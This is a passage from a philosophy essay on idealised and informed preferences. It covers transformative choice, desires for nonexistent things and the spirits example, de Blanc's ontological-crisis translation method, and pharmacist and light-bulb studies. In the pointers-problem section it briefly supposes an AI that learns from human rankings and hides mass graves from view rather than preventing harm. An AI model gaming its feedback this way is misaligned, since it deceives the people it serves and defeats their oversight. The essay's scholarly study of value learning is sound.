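The real Ruth has to decide without an ideal adviser. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that decisions like this are a problem for theories of rational choice. Friedman (2015) sets out and criticises Paul's argument in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having that kind of experience, such as how a new fruit tastes. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, or how she experiences being herself. The farm would probably be both for Ruth.

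The argument Friedman examines concerns the first kind. It starts from the claim that a choice is rational only if it rests on informed preferences between the outcomes. Paul thinks we normally form these preferences by imagining what each outcome would be like for us. If we have never had the relevant kind of experience, we can't imagine it well enough. We could rely on statistics or other people's reports instead, but Paul thinks this would alienate us from our own choices. So we can't choose both rationally and authentically in such cases, which may include deciding whether to have a child or go to war.

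Friedman finds it fairly plausible that preferences should rest on information, but doubts that the missing information matters so much. People who have never had a child can know a great deal about parenthood, including something of how it feels. Paul worries that other people's experiences may not be a guide to our own. But someone who has never met a shark can rationally prefer not to be mauled by one. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that she is the rare person who would find it ecstatic, and Friedman sees no reason to give more weight to similar doubts about parenthood. It is also unclear what is inauthentic about having a child because you have always badly wanted one, even if you haven't imagined it in detail.

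Friedman adds that standard decision theory is not the source of Paul's result, because it requires people to act on their credences and utilities, wherever those came from. The theory can also handle uncertainty about what an experience will be like. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the farm would suit her, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 0.3 chance that it would make her miserable, which would be worth −5. The farm's expected utility is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. She can base the 0.7 on how other newcomers to the valley have fared, even if she cannot imagine her twentieth night of lambing.

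Personal transformation is harder to deal with, because the calculation uses Ruth's current utilities and the farm would change them. Good's theorem gave the doctor a reason to trust a better-informed version of herself, but it assumes that her utilities stay the same. Ruth might predict exactly what her older, farming self would advise and, without making any mistake about the facts, still ignore it because she thinks thirty years in the valley would have narrowed her interests.

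### Improving a watch

Even if we could describe a fully informed Ruth, we would still have to explain why her preferences should count instead of the real Ruth's. This is awkward for subjectivists about welfare, who think that things are good for a person *because* she wants them. David Enoch raised this challenge in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel discusses at length in his 2009 reply.

Enoch uses the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time does not depend on your watch and a better watch will track it more reliably. If the time were simply whatever your watch showed, every reading would be correct and you would have no such reason to improve the watch. Similarly, correcting Ruth's desires makes sense if they are a way of finding out an independent truth about what is good for her. Subjectivists deny that there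 is any such truth, so Enoch asks why they would correct her desires.

They could answer that corrected desires give more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks the theory needs another rationale, because otherwise its supporters are just adjusting it to fit the answers they wanted. They could add that in everyday life we trust our desires more when we know more about the options. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value for our desires to track. He accepts that supporters can avoid his objection by admitting that their theory revises our ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many of the best-known defenders of these accounts say their theories do this.

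Sobel's main reply is that Enoch has overlooked a better rationale, which he illustrates with a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. We might have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste does not spoil the first. We can plan this without knowing which flavour ought to win. The precautions do help her grasp an independent fact, but that fact is what each ice cream tastes like, not which one is best.

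Information about a life has the same role, on Sobel's view. Suppose Ruth wants the farm because she pictures herself on a sunny hillside and has never thought about winter there. She wants the farm as she falsely imagines it, not the farm as it is. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they did not "really" want something. A desire that would last if the person understood its object accurately is more genuinely a desire for that object, so subjectivists have a reason of their own to give it more authority.

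He also doubts Enoch's suspicion that subjectivists have rigged the theory to get the answers they want. Critics of full-information accounts often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and someone who was trying to get particular answers would be unlikely to choose a theory with that problem.

Enoch thinks that subjectivists should start from people's actual desires, because the attraction of their view was that a person's good should not be alien to her. Sobel replies that we don't usually feel alienated from what we would want if we knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask for fear of acquiring desires that were not really one's own.

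Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, was not persuaded. He again starts from the point that philosophers who base value on our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. The ice-cream test shows why this worry is hard to answer. We know that toothpaste is a distortion because we have already agreed to test the flavour of the ice cream. With a whole life, it is much less clear what to screen out. Ruth's dread of lonely evenings might be a distortion like the toothpaste, or a good response to what the farm is really like.

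Sobel's rationale also covers only information and accurate imagination. An account that makes the ideal self calmer or more consistent needs a further reason for those changes. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists do.

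### Which ideal self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to idealisation, has taken the worry about arbitrariness further. Suppose a robot's utility function were written down in one part of its program. We could give the robot any amount of information without changing that function, but we wouldn't need an ideal version of the robot to find out what it wanted, because we could just read the program. People, however, have a mixture of cravings, habits and principles, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. On this view, the procedure determines a person's real values, so we can't choose a procedure by checking that it preserves them.

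One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal self has full information, that self has presumably read the novel. She might say before reading it that the book would corrupt her, and afterwards that it had opened her eyes. She isn't missing any fact about the world in either case.

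We could let her present views about good reasoning decide which procedure to use. But she may be undecided about this too, and those views may themselves need correcting. We could instead use the procedure that she would approve of after going through it, but thorough brainwashing would also pass that test.

Carlsmith accepts that many reasonable procedures may lead to similar results, or at least agree on enough to be useful. He also suspects that people find idealisation more attractive than they should because they first meet it in cases like the petrol one, where the only mistake is about means. When a person's ends conflict, knowing more does not tell her how to balance them. In his view, she can choose to defer to an imagined version of herself, but she can't avoid the choice. For Ruth, choosing the farm would then be partly a way of becoming someone who prefers it.

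### Counting desires as they are

If correcting desires causes this much trouble, perhaps we should not correct them. The philosophers Mark Murphy, Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin have defended versions of the view that a person's actual desires are enough. Much of the case for this view is that misinformed desires are usually instrumental. In the petrol case, we can ignore the man's desire to drink from the bottle and count his desire for gin, without imagining an ideal version of him.

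Sobel describes a similar view of Hubin's, that if someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, this is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch responds that Hubin still has to explain why only some of our actual desires count, but in this case the explanation is fairly simple. If you want one thing purely as a means to another, getting the first without the second gives you nothing that you wanted for its own sake.

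Sobel's 2009 article begins with two cases in which a person's desires seem to need correction. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. If she wants to marry him because she expects to be happy, the actual-desire view has no difficulty, since the marriage will not make her happy. But if she wants to marry him for its own sake, and not just any man who would make her equally happy, then on this view the wedding does give her something she wants.

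Heathwood handles such cases by considering all her desires together. Suppose marrying him is worth 5 to her in itself, but the years of quarrels would frustrate other desires worth 20. Marrying him would then leave her 15 worse off than if she didn't, and we can reach this result without changing any of her desires.

Sobel could reply that the wedding is not worth even the 5, because she would not want this man if she knew what living with him was like. It is hard to say who is right. Some people look back on a bad marriage and are still glad they married the person they loved, which fits Heathwood's approach better. Others say they never wanted that person at all, only someone they had made up, which fits Sobel's better.

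In Sobel's other case, someone would love pineapple if she tried it but has no desire to. If she wants to eat things that taste good, pineapple is a means to that, but she would still seem to benefit from eating it even if she had no interest in finding new foods. Lin's version of the view can explain this. On it, whether something would be good for her depends on the attitudes she would have if she got it, without making her any better informed than she would be then. She would enjoy the taste while eating the pineapple, so it would be good for her. It doesn't follow that she really preferred pineapple before she tried it, any more than it follows that David really wanted to go to the music festival.

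But Lin's version leaves us with the two older Ruths. The farm would satisfy the farmer's desires and journalism would satisfy the journalist's, so to say which life would be better for her, we have to compare an 8 on one scale with a 9 on another. We no longer need one person who can appreciate both lives, but we still need a common scale.

We don't need the scale if we only want to know which life Ruth prefers at twenty-two. We can take what she now wants for its own sake, correct her beliefs about what the farm and the newspaper would bring, and see which offer serves those ends better. If she mainly wants to keep the farm in the family, the facts about the reservoir may settle which offer she prefers. If she wants quiet and adventure about equally, she may have no preference between the two lives.

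## Offerings to ancestor spirits: wanting something that does not exist

On the first evening of every month, Lan puts rice and tea in front of a photograph of her grandparents. She believes their spirits are content when someone feeds them and miserable when nobody does. She wants them to be content for their own sake and expects no favours in return. Suppose there are no spirits.

We could correct Ruth's beliefs about the farm and the newspaper and see which offer served her ends better, but correcting Lan's beliefs also removes the end her offering was meant to serve. If we keep her utilities and correct her credences, "the spirits are content" and "the spirits are miserable" both get probability 0, and "there are no spirits" gets probability 1. She may never have thought about that last outcome, so we may have no utility for it. Whatever utility we choose will be the same whether or not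 she leaves the food, so her options differ only in the price of the rice. The rule then implies that she really prefers to leave nothing, but that conclusion seems hasty.

Lan goes into hospital and asks her brother Bao, who doesn't believe in spirits, to put the food out for her. He might decide that her desire is frustrated and nothing he does can help, or that it no longer applies. He might think that her underlying desire is to honour her grandparents. Or he might look for the real thing that comes closest to a contented spirit and try to bring that about.

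### Frustrated or cancelled?

In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2019) describes a view he calls standard: a desire is an attitude to one proposition, and it is satisfied if that proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. Lan wants her grandparents' spirits to be content. If there are no spirits, the proposition that they are content is false, so her desire is frustrated. But this result depends on how her desire is worded. If she wants no spirit in her family to go hungry, her desire is satisfied because there are no spirits, and it would be satisfied even if Bao threw the rice away.

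The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley offer a third possibility in "Desires" (2008). They argue that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition:

| Condition | Object | The desire is |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Satisfied |
| True | False | Frustrated |
| False | True or false | Cancelled |

*Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about an article by McDaniel and Bradley, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. The desire is conditional on Santa existing. Since he doesn't, the desire is cancelled, which means it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley compare this to a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails, so nobody wins or loses. An ordinary desire can't be cancelled, because its condition is trivial and always holds.

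They also apply the theory to desires that a person has only on the condition that the desires last. In a case that Shaw reconstructs from their article, Tom wants to eat but then loses his appetite. It seems wrong to say that his earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and just as wrong to say that it is frustrated if he goes to bed instead.

A desire can seem conditional when it is not. The blog post argues that someone who wants tea only if there is sugar simply wants tea with sugar, so running out of sugar frustrates her desire. The test is whether going without is in some way bad from her point of view. McDaniel and Bradley had also suggested that wanting Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not causing a billion deaths. The post objects that we would still want Bob to be happy, but would want to avoid the deaths more. Bradley replied in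 a comment that this account seemed better.

We can apply the same test to Lan by asking how she would feel if there were no spirits. She might say it would be terrible, because her grandparents would be gone completely. Then she wants them both to exist and to be content, and the facts frustrate her desire. Or she might say it would be a relief to know that nobody was hungry, in which case the facts cancel her desire. I suspect many people in her position would say both. They would then have a frustrated desire that the dead still exist and a cancelled desire that the dead be content if they do exist.

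We can't tell from her preferences between content and miserable spirits which answer she would give. The blog post makes a similar point about chocolate. You can prefer craving chocolate and eating it to craving it and going without, and still have no desire for chocolate. Bradley replied that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, more like an urge. But to work out how bad the truth is for Lan, we mainly need to know where she ranks "no spirits".

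Shaw doubts that Tom's case requires a third category. We can call a desire satisfied because its content is true, or because it has ended in the normal way, as eating ends hunger. If Tom eats after losing his appetite, it is true that he eats, but his desire can't end normally because it has already ended. So we can explain why calling the desire satisfied sounds wrong without changing the theory of desire. Shaw adds that McDaniel and Bradley's account may still have other advantages.

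This is a good reply about Tom, but it doesn't obviously help with Lan, who still has her desire. If anything, the two kinds of satisfaction diverge for her in the opposite way. Once she has put out the rice, she feels at peace until the next month, so her urge ends as it usually does, even though its content is false.

### A ritual without spirits

Neither verdict gives Bao a reason to put out the rice. But people have kept up such offerings without believing in spirits. The third-century BCE Chinese scholar Xunzi thought that nature followed constant laws and that there were no spirits to influence it. As Seiwert explains in *Xunzi*, he still gave sacrifice a central place in civilised life. Xunzi traced sacrifice to the feelings that come over people when they remember the dead, sometimes while enjoying themselves with friends. He thought these feelings would remain frustrated if people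 had no proper way to express them.

Xunzi describes a man who presents each dish as though someone were going to taste it. When the guests have gone, he changes his clothes and weeps as though someone had really left. Xunzi says educated people regard all this as part of human life, while the common people think they are serving ghosts.

If Lan is like Xunzi's educated people, Bao can give her what she wants, since someone can honour her grandparents even if they no longer exist. But Xunzi's account doesn't show that she is like them. He explains where sacrifice comes from, and what causes a desire may differ from what the desire is for, as it did for the daughter whose parents encouraged her to love cooking. His common people may have felt the same grief and still wanted to feed a ghost. We can't tell from watching Lan either, because she would put out the same rice to feed her grandparents,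 to remember them or to please her mother.

It would help to know whether she would be content with a different tribute. If Bao suggested planting a tree in her ancestors' memory and she replied that they couldn't eat a tree, her reply would suggest that she wanted more than to honour them.

### De Blanc's method

Bao's last option was to look for the real thing closest to a contented spirit. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a formal method for a similar problem in artificial agents. An agent's utility function may be defined over the states of its model of the world, or its "ontology". If the agent replaces the model with a better one, its utility function may no longer apply to anything. For example, a programmer might define an agent's goal in terms of the movement of atoms, but the agent might then adopt a quantum model that does not include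 atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. LessWrong's page on ontological crises gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a human example.

An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually want it to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for that. If Lan took this approach, she would care about her own peace of mind and not about her grandparents.

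His solution is to translate each new state into old ones. The translation, φ, gives the probability that a new state corresponds to each old state, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities:

U_new(new state) = sum over old states s of φ(s | new state) × U_old(s)

To find φ, we ignore what the states are called and look at what each model predicts. Let T0(x) and T1(x) represent how an action x changes the state in the old and new models, and let A0 and A1 represent what the agent observes in each state. We also need a translation ψ from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) We then choose φ and ψ together to make this cost as small as possible:

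Cost = sum over actions x of [D(T1(x) ‖ ψ T0(x) φ) + D(T0(x) ‖ φ T1(x) ψ)] + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + D(A0 ‖ A1 ψ)

The expression ψ T0(x) φ means we translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict what x will do, and translate the result back. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an approximation q is from a true probability distribution p. It is the sum of p × log(p/q), which is 0 if p and q match. We add up this divergence over all the starting states. A good translation therefore lets each model reproduce the other's predictions.

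Suppose that Lan's old model has two states, content spirits with a utility of 1 and miserable spirits with a utility of 0. Leaving food makes the spirits content, and leaving nothing makes them miserable. She can't see them, but she sleeps well when they are content and badly when they are not. In the new model, there are no spirits. If she leaves food, there is an even chance that mice will eat it or that it will go stale, and she sleeps well in either case because her conscience is clear. If she leaves nothing, guilt keeps her awake. The best translation is:

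| New state | Corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mice eat the food, she sleeps well | Content spirits | 1 |
| The food goes stale, she sleeps well | Content spirits | 1 |
| No food, she sleeps badly | Miserable spirits | 0 |

In the other direction, ψ translates "content spirits" into an even chance of the first two states, and "miserable spirits" into the third. To check one term, suppose she leaves food. The old model predicts content spirits, and ψ turns this into an even chance of mice or stale rice, which is what the new model predicts. The other terms match too, so the cost is 0, and no other translation achieves this. For instance, if we translated stale rice as an even chance of content or miserable spirits, the old model would give a probability of only 0.5 to a good night's sleep that was certain, which would add at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the cost.

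So the method finds a perfect translation even though there are no spirits. De Blanc looks for a close match because two models of the same reality should resemble each other. Lan's old model predicted her nights correctly, but she was wrong about why, and the cost doesn't measure that error. A low cost is therefore not evidence that what she wanted exists.

The translation also doesn't settle whether Lan should now value leaving food or sleeping well, since the two always go together. We can separate them by adding a sleeping pill to both models. In the old model, the pill lets her sleep well while the spirits are miserable, which is a third state with a utility of 0. In the new model, the pill creates a fourth state, in which she leaves no food and sleeps well. The best translation again has a cost of 0, and it matches the new pill state with the old one, so sleeping well without leaving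 food has a utility of 0. Lan should then value leaving the food. She now wants something like Xunzi's ritual, but only because her old model was detailed enough to include the pill.

De Blanc tested the method on a robot-like agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four locations, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. He ran a search program ten times from random starting values, and the best result matched the new ends with the old ends. It matched the new middle location with each of the two old middle ones with a probability of about one half. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as we would expect. If its old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would have been about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

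The corridor is an easier case because it exists and the agent was wrong only about its length. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it would take too much computation for large ones.

### The pointers problem

Bao has a further difficulty, because Lan still believes in spirits and he has to act for her using his own model. The helper in *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) is an AI in much the same position. Wentworth represents a person as an agent who maximises expected utility using a model of the world. The person's utility is mostly a function of latent variables, which the person infers rather than observes directly. They include trees, other people's happiness and, for someone like Lan, the contentment of spirits.

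People want these variables to actually have certain values, not just to believe that they do. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. They rank a world lower if they notice a mass grave in the pictures, so the AI may learn to keep genocides out of the news. Similarly, Bao could bribe a medium to tell Lan that her grandparents were delighted with their rice. That would raise her estimate of their contentment, but she wouldn't say it gave her what she wanted.

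The estimate in the genocide example gets a fact wrong, but there is no fact about how content the spirits are. If Bao uses Lan's model, he will make false predictions, and if he uses his own, he can't use it to work out the spirits' contentment. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means here.

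Wentworth thinks we can probably solve this for trees. You can learn something about other trees by looking at one, and even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. He doubts that "ghost" corresponds to anything. This is a better answer than de Blanc's method gave for Lan, because it allows a translation to fail.

In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski argues that even the best available translation may not be what the person should want. For example, people may treat depression as a single hidden condition when it is a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. A helper that knew only about the symptoms would have no variable for depression to reduce, and it should not solve this by convincing everyone that depression had been cured.

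Demski suggests that the helper should use whatever model the person would trust to track what she cares about. For example, someone might trust a brilliant psychiatrist more than herself to judge how depressed she is, even if she doesn't understand the psychiatrist's theory. This works well if her idea of an expert is sensible. But Lan might trust the medium more than anyone else about spirits, and then Bao would still have his original problem.

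### Rescuing a utility function

We could instead ask how Lan should change her own values once she knows the truth. In the Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky recommends keeping as much of one's original values as possible. He imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learn that heat is just the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should value the moving particles as they valued warmth, rather than despair because "real" heat does not exist. His default rule is that if X turns out to be made of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

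This doesn't work for Lan's spirits, which aren't made of anything. A closer comparison is Yudkowsky's example of people who came to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. When they learn that there is no caloric, it seems more sensible for them to go back to their liking for warmth and start again from there than to look for the most similar fluid, or perhaps for electricity. He recommends the same for someone who thinks that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. They should return to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory rather than look for the nearest thing to a god.

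If Lan loved her grandparents before she heard about their spirits, we can use that love to work out what she would want now. She might want to honour them, or to look after their surviving friends. But if she grew up believing in the spirits, she may have no earlier feelings to go back to. Yudkowsky considers aliens born with a sense that right actions are those commanded by an all-knowing Hive Queen. When they find out that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier view to return to, and might settle for obeying a queen who knows a lot.

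Going back can also remove too much. Yudkowsky points out that Christian beliefs about souls helped produce opposition to slavery. Someone who gave up those beliefs would not want to give up everything she had concluded from them. Lan may have learned to keep promises because she believed her grandparents' spirits were listening, and she may now value keeping promises for its own sake.

A person who knows she is confused about warmth could become someone who doesn't care about it, or someone who cares about moving particles. Yudkowsky accepts that both are consistent and that neither would want to become the other. So she can't use consistency to choose between them. He appeals instead to what seems sensible to her while she is still confused, and says it would be odd to end up valuing nothing.

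### Which translation is right?

*Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that many examples of ontological crises have a fairly obvious solution, which may make the problem look easier than it is. De Blanc's agent, for example, should clearly go to the end of the longer corridor. Similarity of structure works well there because most of what the agent believed about the corridor was true. In Lan's case, it identifies whatever had the effects she attributed to the spirits, but those effects weren't why she wanted the spirits to be content.

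Her own later judgment seems a better guide. But Demski describes someone for whom the happiness of ancestral ghosts is the reason to be honest, work hard and not murder relatives. If this person learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep these values and drop only the explanation. She might drop everything she had justified by the ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have had anyway, and keep those. Demski suggests that she might not trust her first reaction and would want help thinking it through. We could ask what she would conclude after careful thought, but careful people may still reach different conclusions, like the two copies of Ruth.

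People may not translate their values at all. Wei Dai writes in a 2012 post, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, that we have little idea how to do it. Dai thinks we mostly keep our old model and our old values, and use the new physics only where we need better predictions. Similarly, Lan might say she no longer believes in spirits if anyone asked, but still feel that her grandparents would be hungry if she forgot the rice.

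I think her present attitudes partly settle what she wants. If she would be just as happy with another tribute, she wants to honour her grandparents. If she would regard a ritual without spirits as a waste of rice, honouring them is not what she wants, and her desire is frustrated or cancelled. If she has no view, there may not yet be a fact about what she really prefers, and she will have to decide what to care about.

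Bao can act without knowing which of these is true. If Lan wants to honour her grandparents, putting out the rice helps her do it. If her desire is frustrated or cancelled, he wastes a bowl of rice. She also wants him to do what she asked, and that desire does not depend on whether spirits exist.

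## A shopper buying branded painkillers: measuring what informed people choose

Some people who buy headache pills are pharmacists, so we can use their choices to estimate what other shoppers would buy if they knew as much about the pills. Bao has no similar way to learn what Lan would do on the first evening of the month if she knew the truth about spirits. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin for $1.99, with the same dose, directions and active ingredient. A shopper who picks the Bayer may know all this and simply like the brand, or she may think that Bayer works better, and we can't tell which from her receipt.

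Harsanyi's name for what the receipt shows is a "manifest" preference. In an essay of 1977, he contrasted manifest preferences, which may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion, with a person's fully informed true preferences. Economists who try to measure the difference usually treat a choice as a true preference plus an error:

v = v\* + e

Here v is how much more, in dollars, the shopper thinks the branded aspirin is worth to her than the store brand, v\* is how much more it is really worth to her, and e is her mistake. She buys Bayer if v is at least the price gap of $4.30. Suppose she thinks Bayer is worth $5 more, but it is really worth only $1 more, because she likes the packaging. She then pays an extra $4.30 for something worth an extra $1 to her, and would be $3.30 better off with the store brand.

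We can learn about v by watching her shop, but we can't tell how much of it is error. For that, we need either people whose error is probably zero or a way to remove the error from ordinary people's choices. Either way, we have to assume that v\* stays the same.

### Pharmacists and aspirin

Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, took the first approach. They had records from 125,114 American households that scanned their shopping at home between 2004 and 2011. Surveys of the same households recorded occupation, and in one survey respondents had to pick out the active ingredients of five brands of headache remedy. The average respondent got 59% right and pharmacists got 89%.

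National brands made up 26% of the headache pills that the average household bought, but only 9% in households where the main shopper was a pharmacist. Pharmacists differ from other people in many ways, so the researchers compared purchases of the same type of pill in the same chain, area and quarter, and adjusted for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership. After these adjustments, pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the store brand. Nurses and other health workers were 8 points more likely.

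Knowledge seems to explain why pharmacists and doctors were more likely than other shoppers to buy store-brand painkillers. Among shoppers who knew all five ingredients and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe, being a pharmacist or doctor made little difference. Free samples and staff discounts don't seem to explain the gap, since it was about as large among shoppers who were not currently working. Thrift doesn't seem to explain it either, since pharmacists and doctors were no more likely than anyone else to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, whereas chefs were 12 percentage points more likely to.

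The method doesn't assume that the cheap product is the right one. Some medical professionals recommend national brands of contact lens solution because they doubt the quality of store brands. In most food and drink categories, chefs bought national brands about as often as other people did, so there was little sign that other people were making a mistake.

Bronnenberg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors do. At current prices, the national brands' share would fall from 26% to 12%, total spending would fall by 14%, and shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4% of what they now spend. If the manufacturers responded by cutting prices, the gain would rise to 15%, and the national brands' share would recover to 29%, because informed shoppers are willing to buy Bayer when it doesn't cost three times as much. Across all the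 health and food products in the study, the average household would gain $7.92 a year at current prices. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about demand and pricing, and the researchers call the welfare results suggestive.

### Do pharmacists want the same things?

The central assumption is that the brand's true value is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers. This is plausible for headache pills, because nearly everyone who buys them wants the headache to stop. Health workers and other people also choose similar ingredients and forms of pill, which is some evidence for the assumption. Bronnenberg and colleagues argue that any remaining difference would probably lead them to underestimate shoppers' mistakes, because doctors are likely to care more than most people about the quality of medicine.

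That argument addresses the quality of the pills but not the comfort a brand can provide. Suppose a man buys Bayer because his mother always kept it in the bathroom cabinet, and he would still buy it after a degree in pharmacology. The study allows for real comfort from brands, but it estimates the amount from what pharmacists buy, and pharmacists may be less sentimental about pills. Years of training can change what a person cares about as well as what she knows, which was part of the difficulty with Ruth's adviser. Experts may also be better at telling which facts matter and at making decisions, so we can't attribute the whole difference between their purchases and other shoppers' to facts a label could supply.

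Placebo effects cause a different problem. Suppose the shopper's faith in Bayer makes it relieve her headaches better, and she is paying $4.30 for extra relief that is worth $5 to her. If a pharmacist tells her the truth and the effect disappears, she loses 70 cents. The study notes that its model cannot deal with this case, because the information changes the value of the product. Her informed self would buy the store brand, but would *advise* her to buy Bayer while she still has her faith in it.

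### Telling people about light bulbs

We can avoid comparing two kinds of people by informing some of them at random. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) did this with light bulbs. At the time, the main alternative to a traditional incandescent bulb was a compact fluorescent (CFL), which used about a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long. Most American sockets still held other kinds of bulb. People might not have known about the savings, or they might have disliked the light from CFLs.

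In an online experiment, 1,533 people from a nationally representative panel each had $10 to spend. They chose between one compact fluorescent bulb (CFL) and four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. One choice, picked at random, took effect, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In the treatment group, one screen showed that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with CFLs, including bulbs and electricity. The control group read about topics such as trends in bulb sales.

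When both packages cost $4, about 77% of the treatment group chose the CFL, and the rest still chose incandescents even with the information. The CFL's share was 12 percentage points higher than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for the CFL, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. Some people might have chosen the CFL to please the experimenters, so part of the treatment group also read about its drawbacks, mercury content and slow warm-up. The effect on those people was about the same.

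Allcott and Taubinsky measure people's error by how much the information changes what they would pay. Before reading anything, some people would have paid up to a dollar more for the incandescents, or 50 cents more on average. The information raised the CFL's value to people like them by $2.11. On this measure they really preferred the CFL by $1.61, so a $1 subsidy that got them to buy it would make them better off. About 4% of people would not take the CFL even when it was $10 cheaper. The calculation assumes that they valued the incandescents at $15 more on average. Subtracting an error of $1.77 means that a ban on incandescents would cost them about $13 each. In the main estimate, the best policy is a subsidy of about $3, and a ban does more harm than good.

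This analysis requires the information to be what they call a "pure nudge", which fully informs people, makes them attend to energy costs and has no other effect. They regard this assumption as perhaps the weakest point of their approach. When the experimenters later asked about the electricity savings, only about 30% of the treatment group gave roughly the right figure, and the effect on those people was a third larger. Many informed people also valued the two packages within a few dollars of each other, which is odd if they had fully taken in a $40 saving. If this was due to a bias that the information did not remove, a ban could have been worthwhile after all. So even with a randomised experiment, what we conclude people prefer depends on when we decide they are informed enough.

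In a second experiment, in four home improvement stores, research assistants showed half of 1,087 shoppers the energy costs of the bulbs they were planning to buy. This had no detectable effect on what they bought, and it is unlikely to have raised the share of purchases that were compact fluorescent bulbs (CFLs) by more than about 6 percentage points. An extra 20% discount on CFLs raised that share by about 10 points. One possible explanation is that store displays had already informed the control group, which would mean most shoppers were getting what they wanted. Another is that shoppers in a busy aisle didn't use what they had just learned, so they may still have been making mistakes.

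Randomisation ensures that the two groups wanted the same things on average before the experiment, but the information may still have changed what people wanted. If someone buys the CFL because the screen reminded her that she hates waste, it is hard to say whether the experimenters uncovered a preference or helped to create one.

### Simulating informed opinion

Political scientists have applied the pharmacist method to opinions, with a statistical model in place of the pharmacists. Larry Bartels used it in 1996 to study voting, and Scott Althaus used it for opinions on policy in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). The researcher takes a survey that includes a quiz on political facts. She fits a model f that predicts a person's opinion from their quiz score, their demographic characteristics X, and the interactions between these, since knowledge may go with different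 opinions in different groups. Then she gives everyone the top score, leaves their other characteristics as they are, and averages the predictions:

Informed support = (1/n) × sum over people i of f(top score, X_i)

Suppose a country is half urban and half rural, and is considering a higher petrol tax. Among urban people, 60% support the increase, whether or not they are well informed. Among rural people, support is 40% for the well informed and 20% for everyone else. If 30% of rural people are well informed, overall rural support is 26%, and a national poll would show 43% support. Simulating a fully informed public raises rural support to 40% and national support to 50%. Polling only the well informed would give a different result. If 60% of urban people are well informed, the well-informed group is two-thirds urban, and 53% of it supports the increase.

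Althaus concluded that low and uneven knowledge can make polls seriously misrepresent public opinion. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij has proposed a "modelled democracy", which would use such simulations to work out how people would vote if they were informed, without taking the vote away from anyone.

I find this much less convincing than the aspirin study. In the petrol example, perhaps some rural people follow politics *because* they worry about the climate. Their 40% support would then reflect that worry as well as their knowledge, and teaching their neighbours the same facts would not make the neighbours worry. The model can adjust for income or region, which the survey records, but not for a difference in ends that nobody measured. People also disagree about ends far more in politics than in treating headaches. And a quiz on which party controls the legislature doesn't test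 whether someone knows what a petrol tax would do.

### The cafeteria

In all these studies, people could be wrong about at least one fact. Behavioural economists have also tried to recover true preferences when people's choices change for reasons that have nothing to do with the facts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this attempt fails. They take the word "purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

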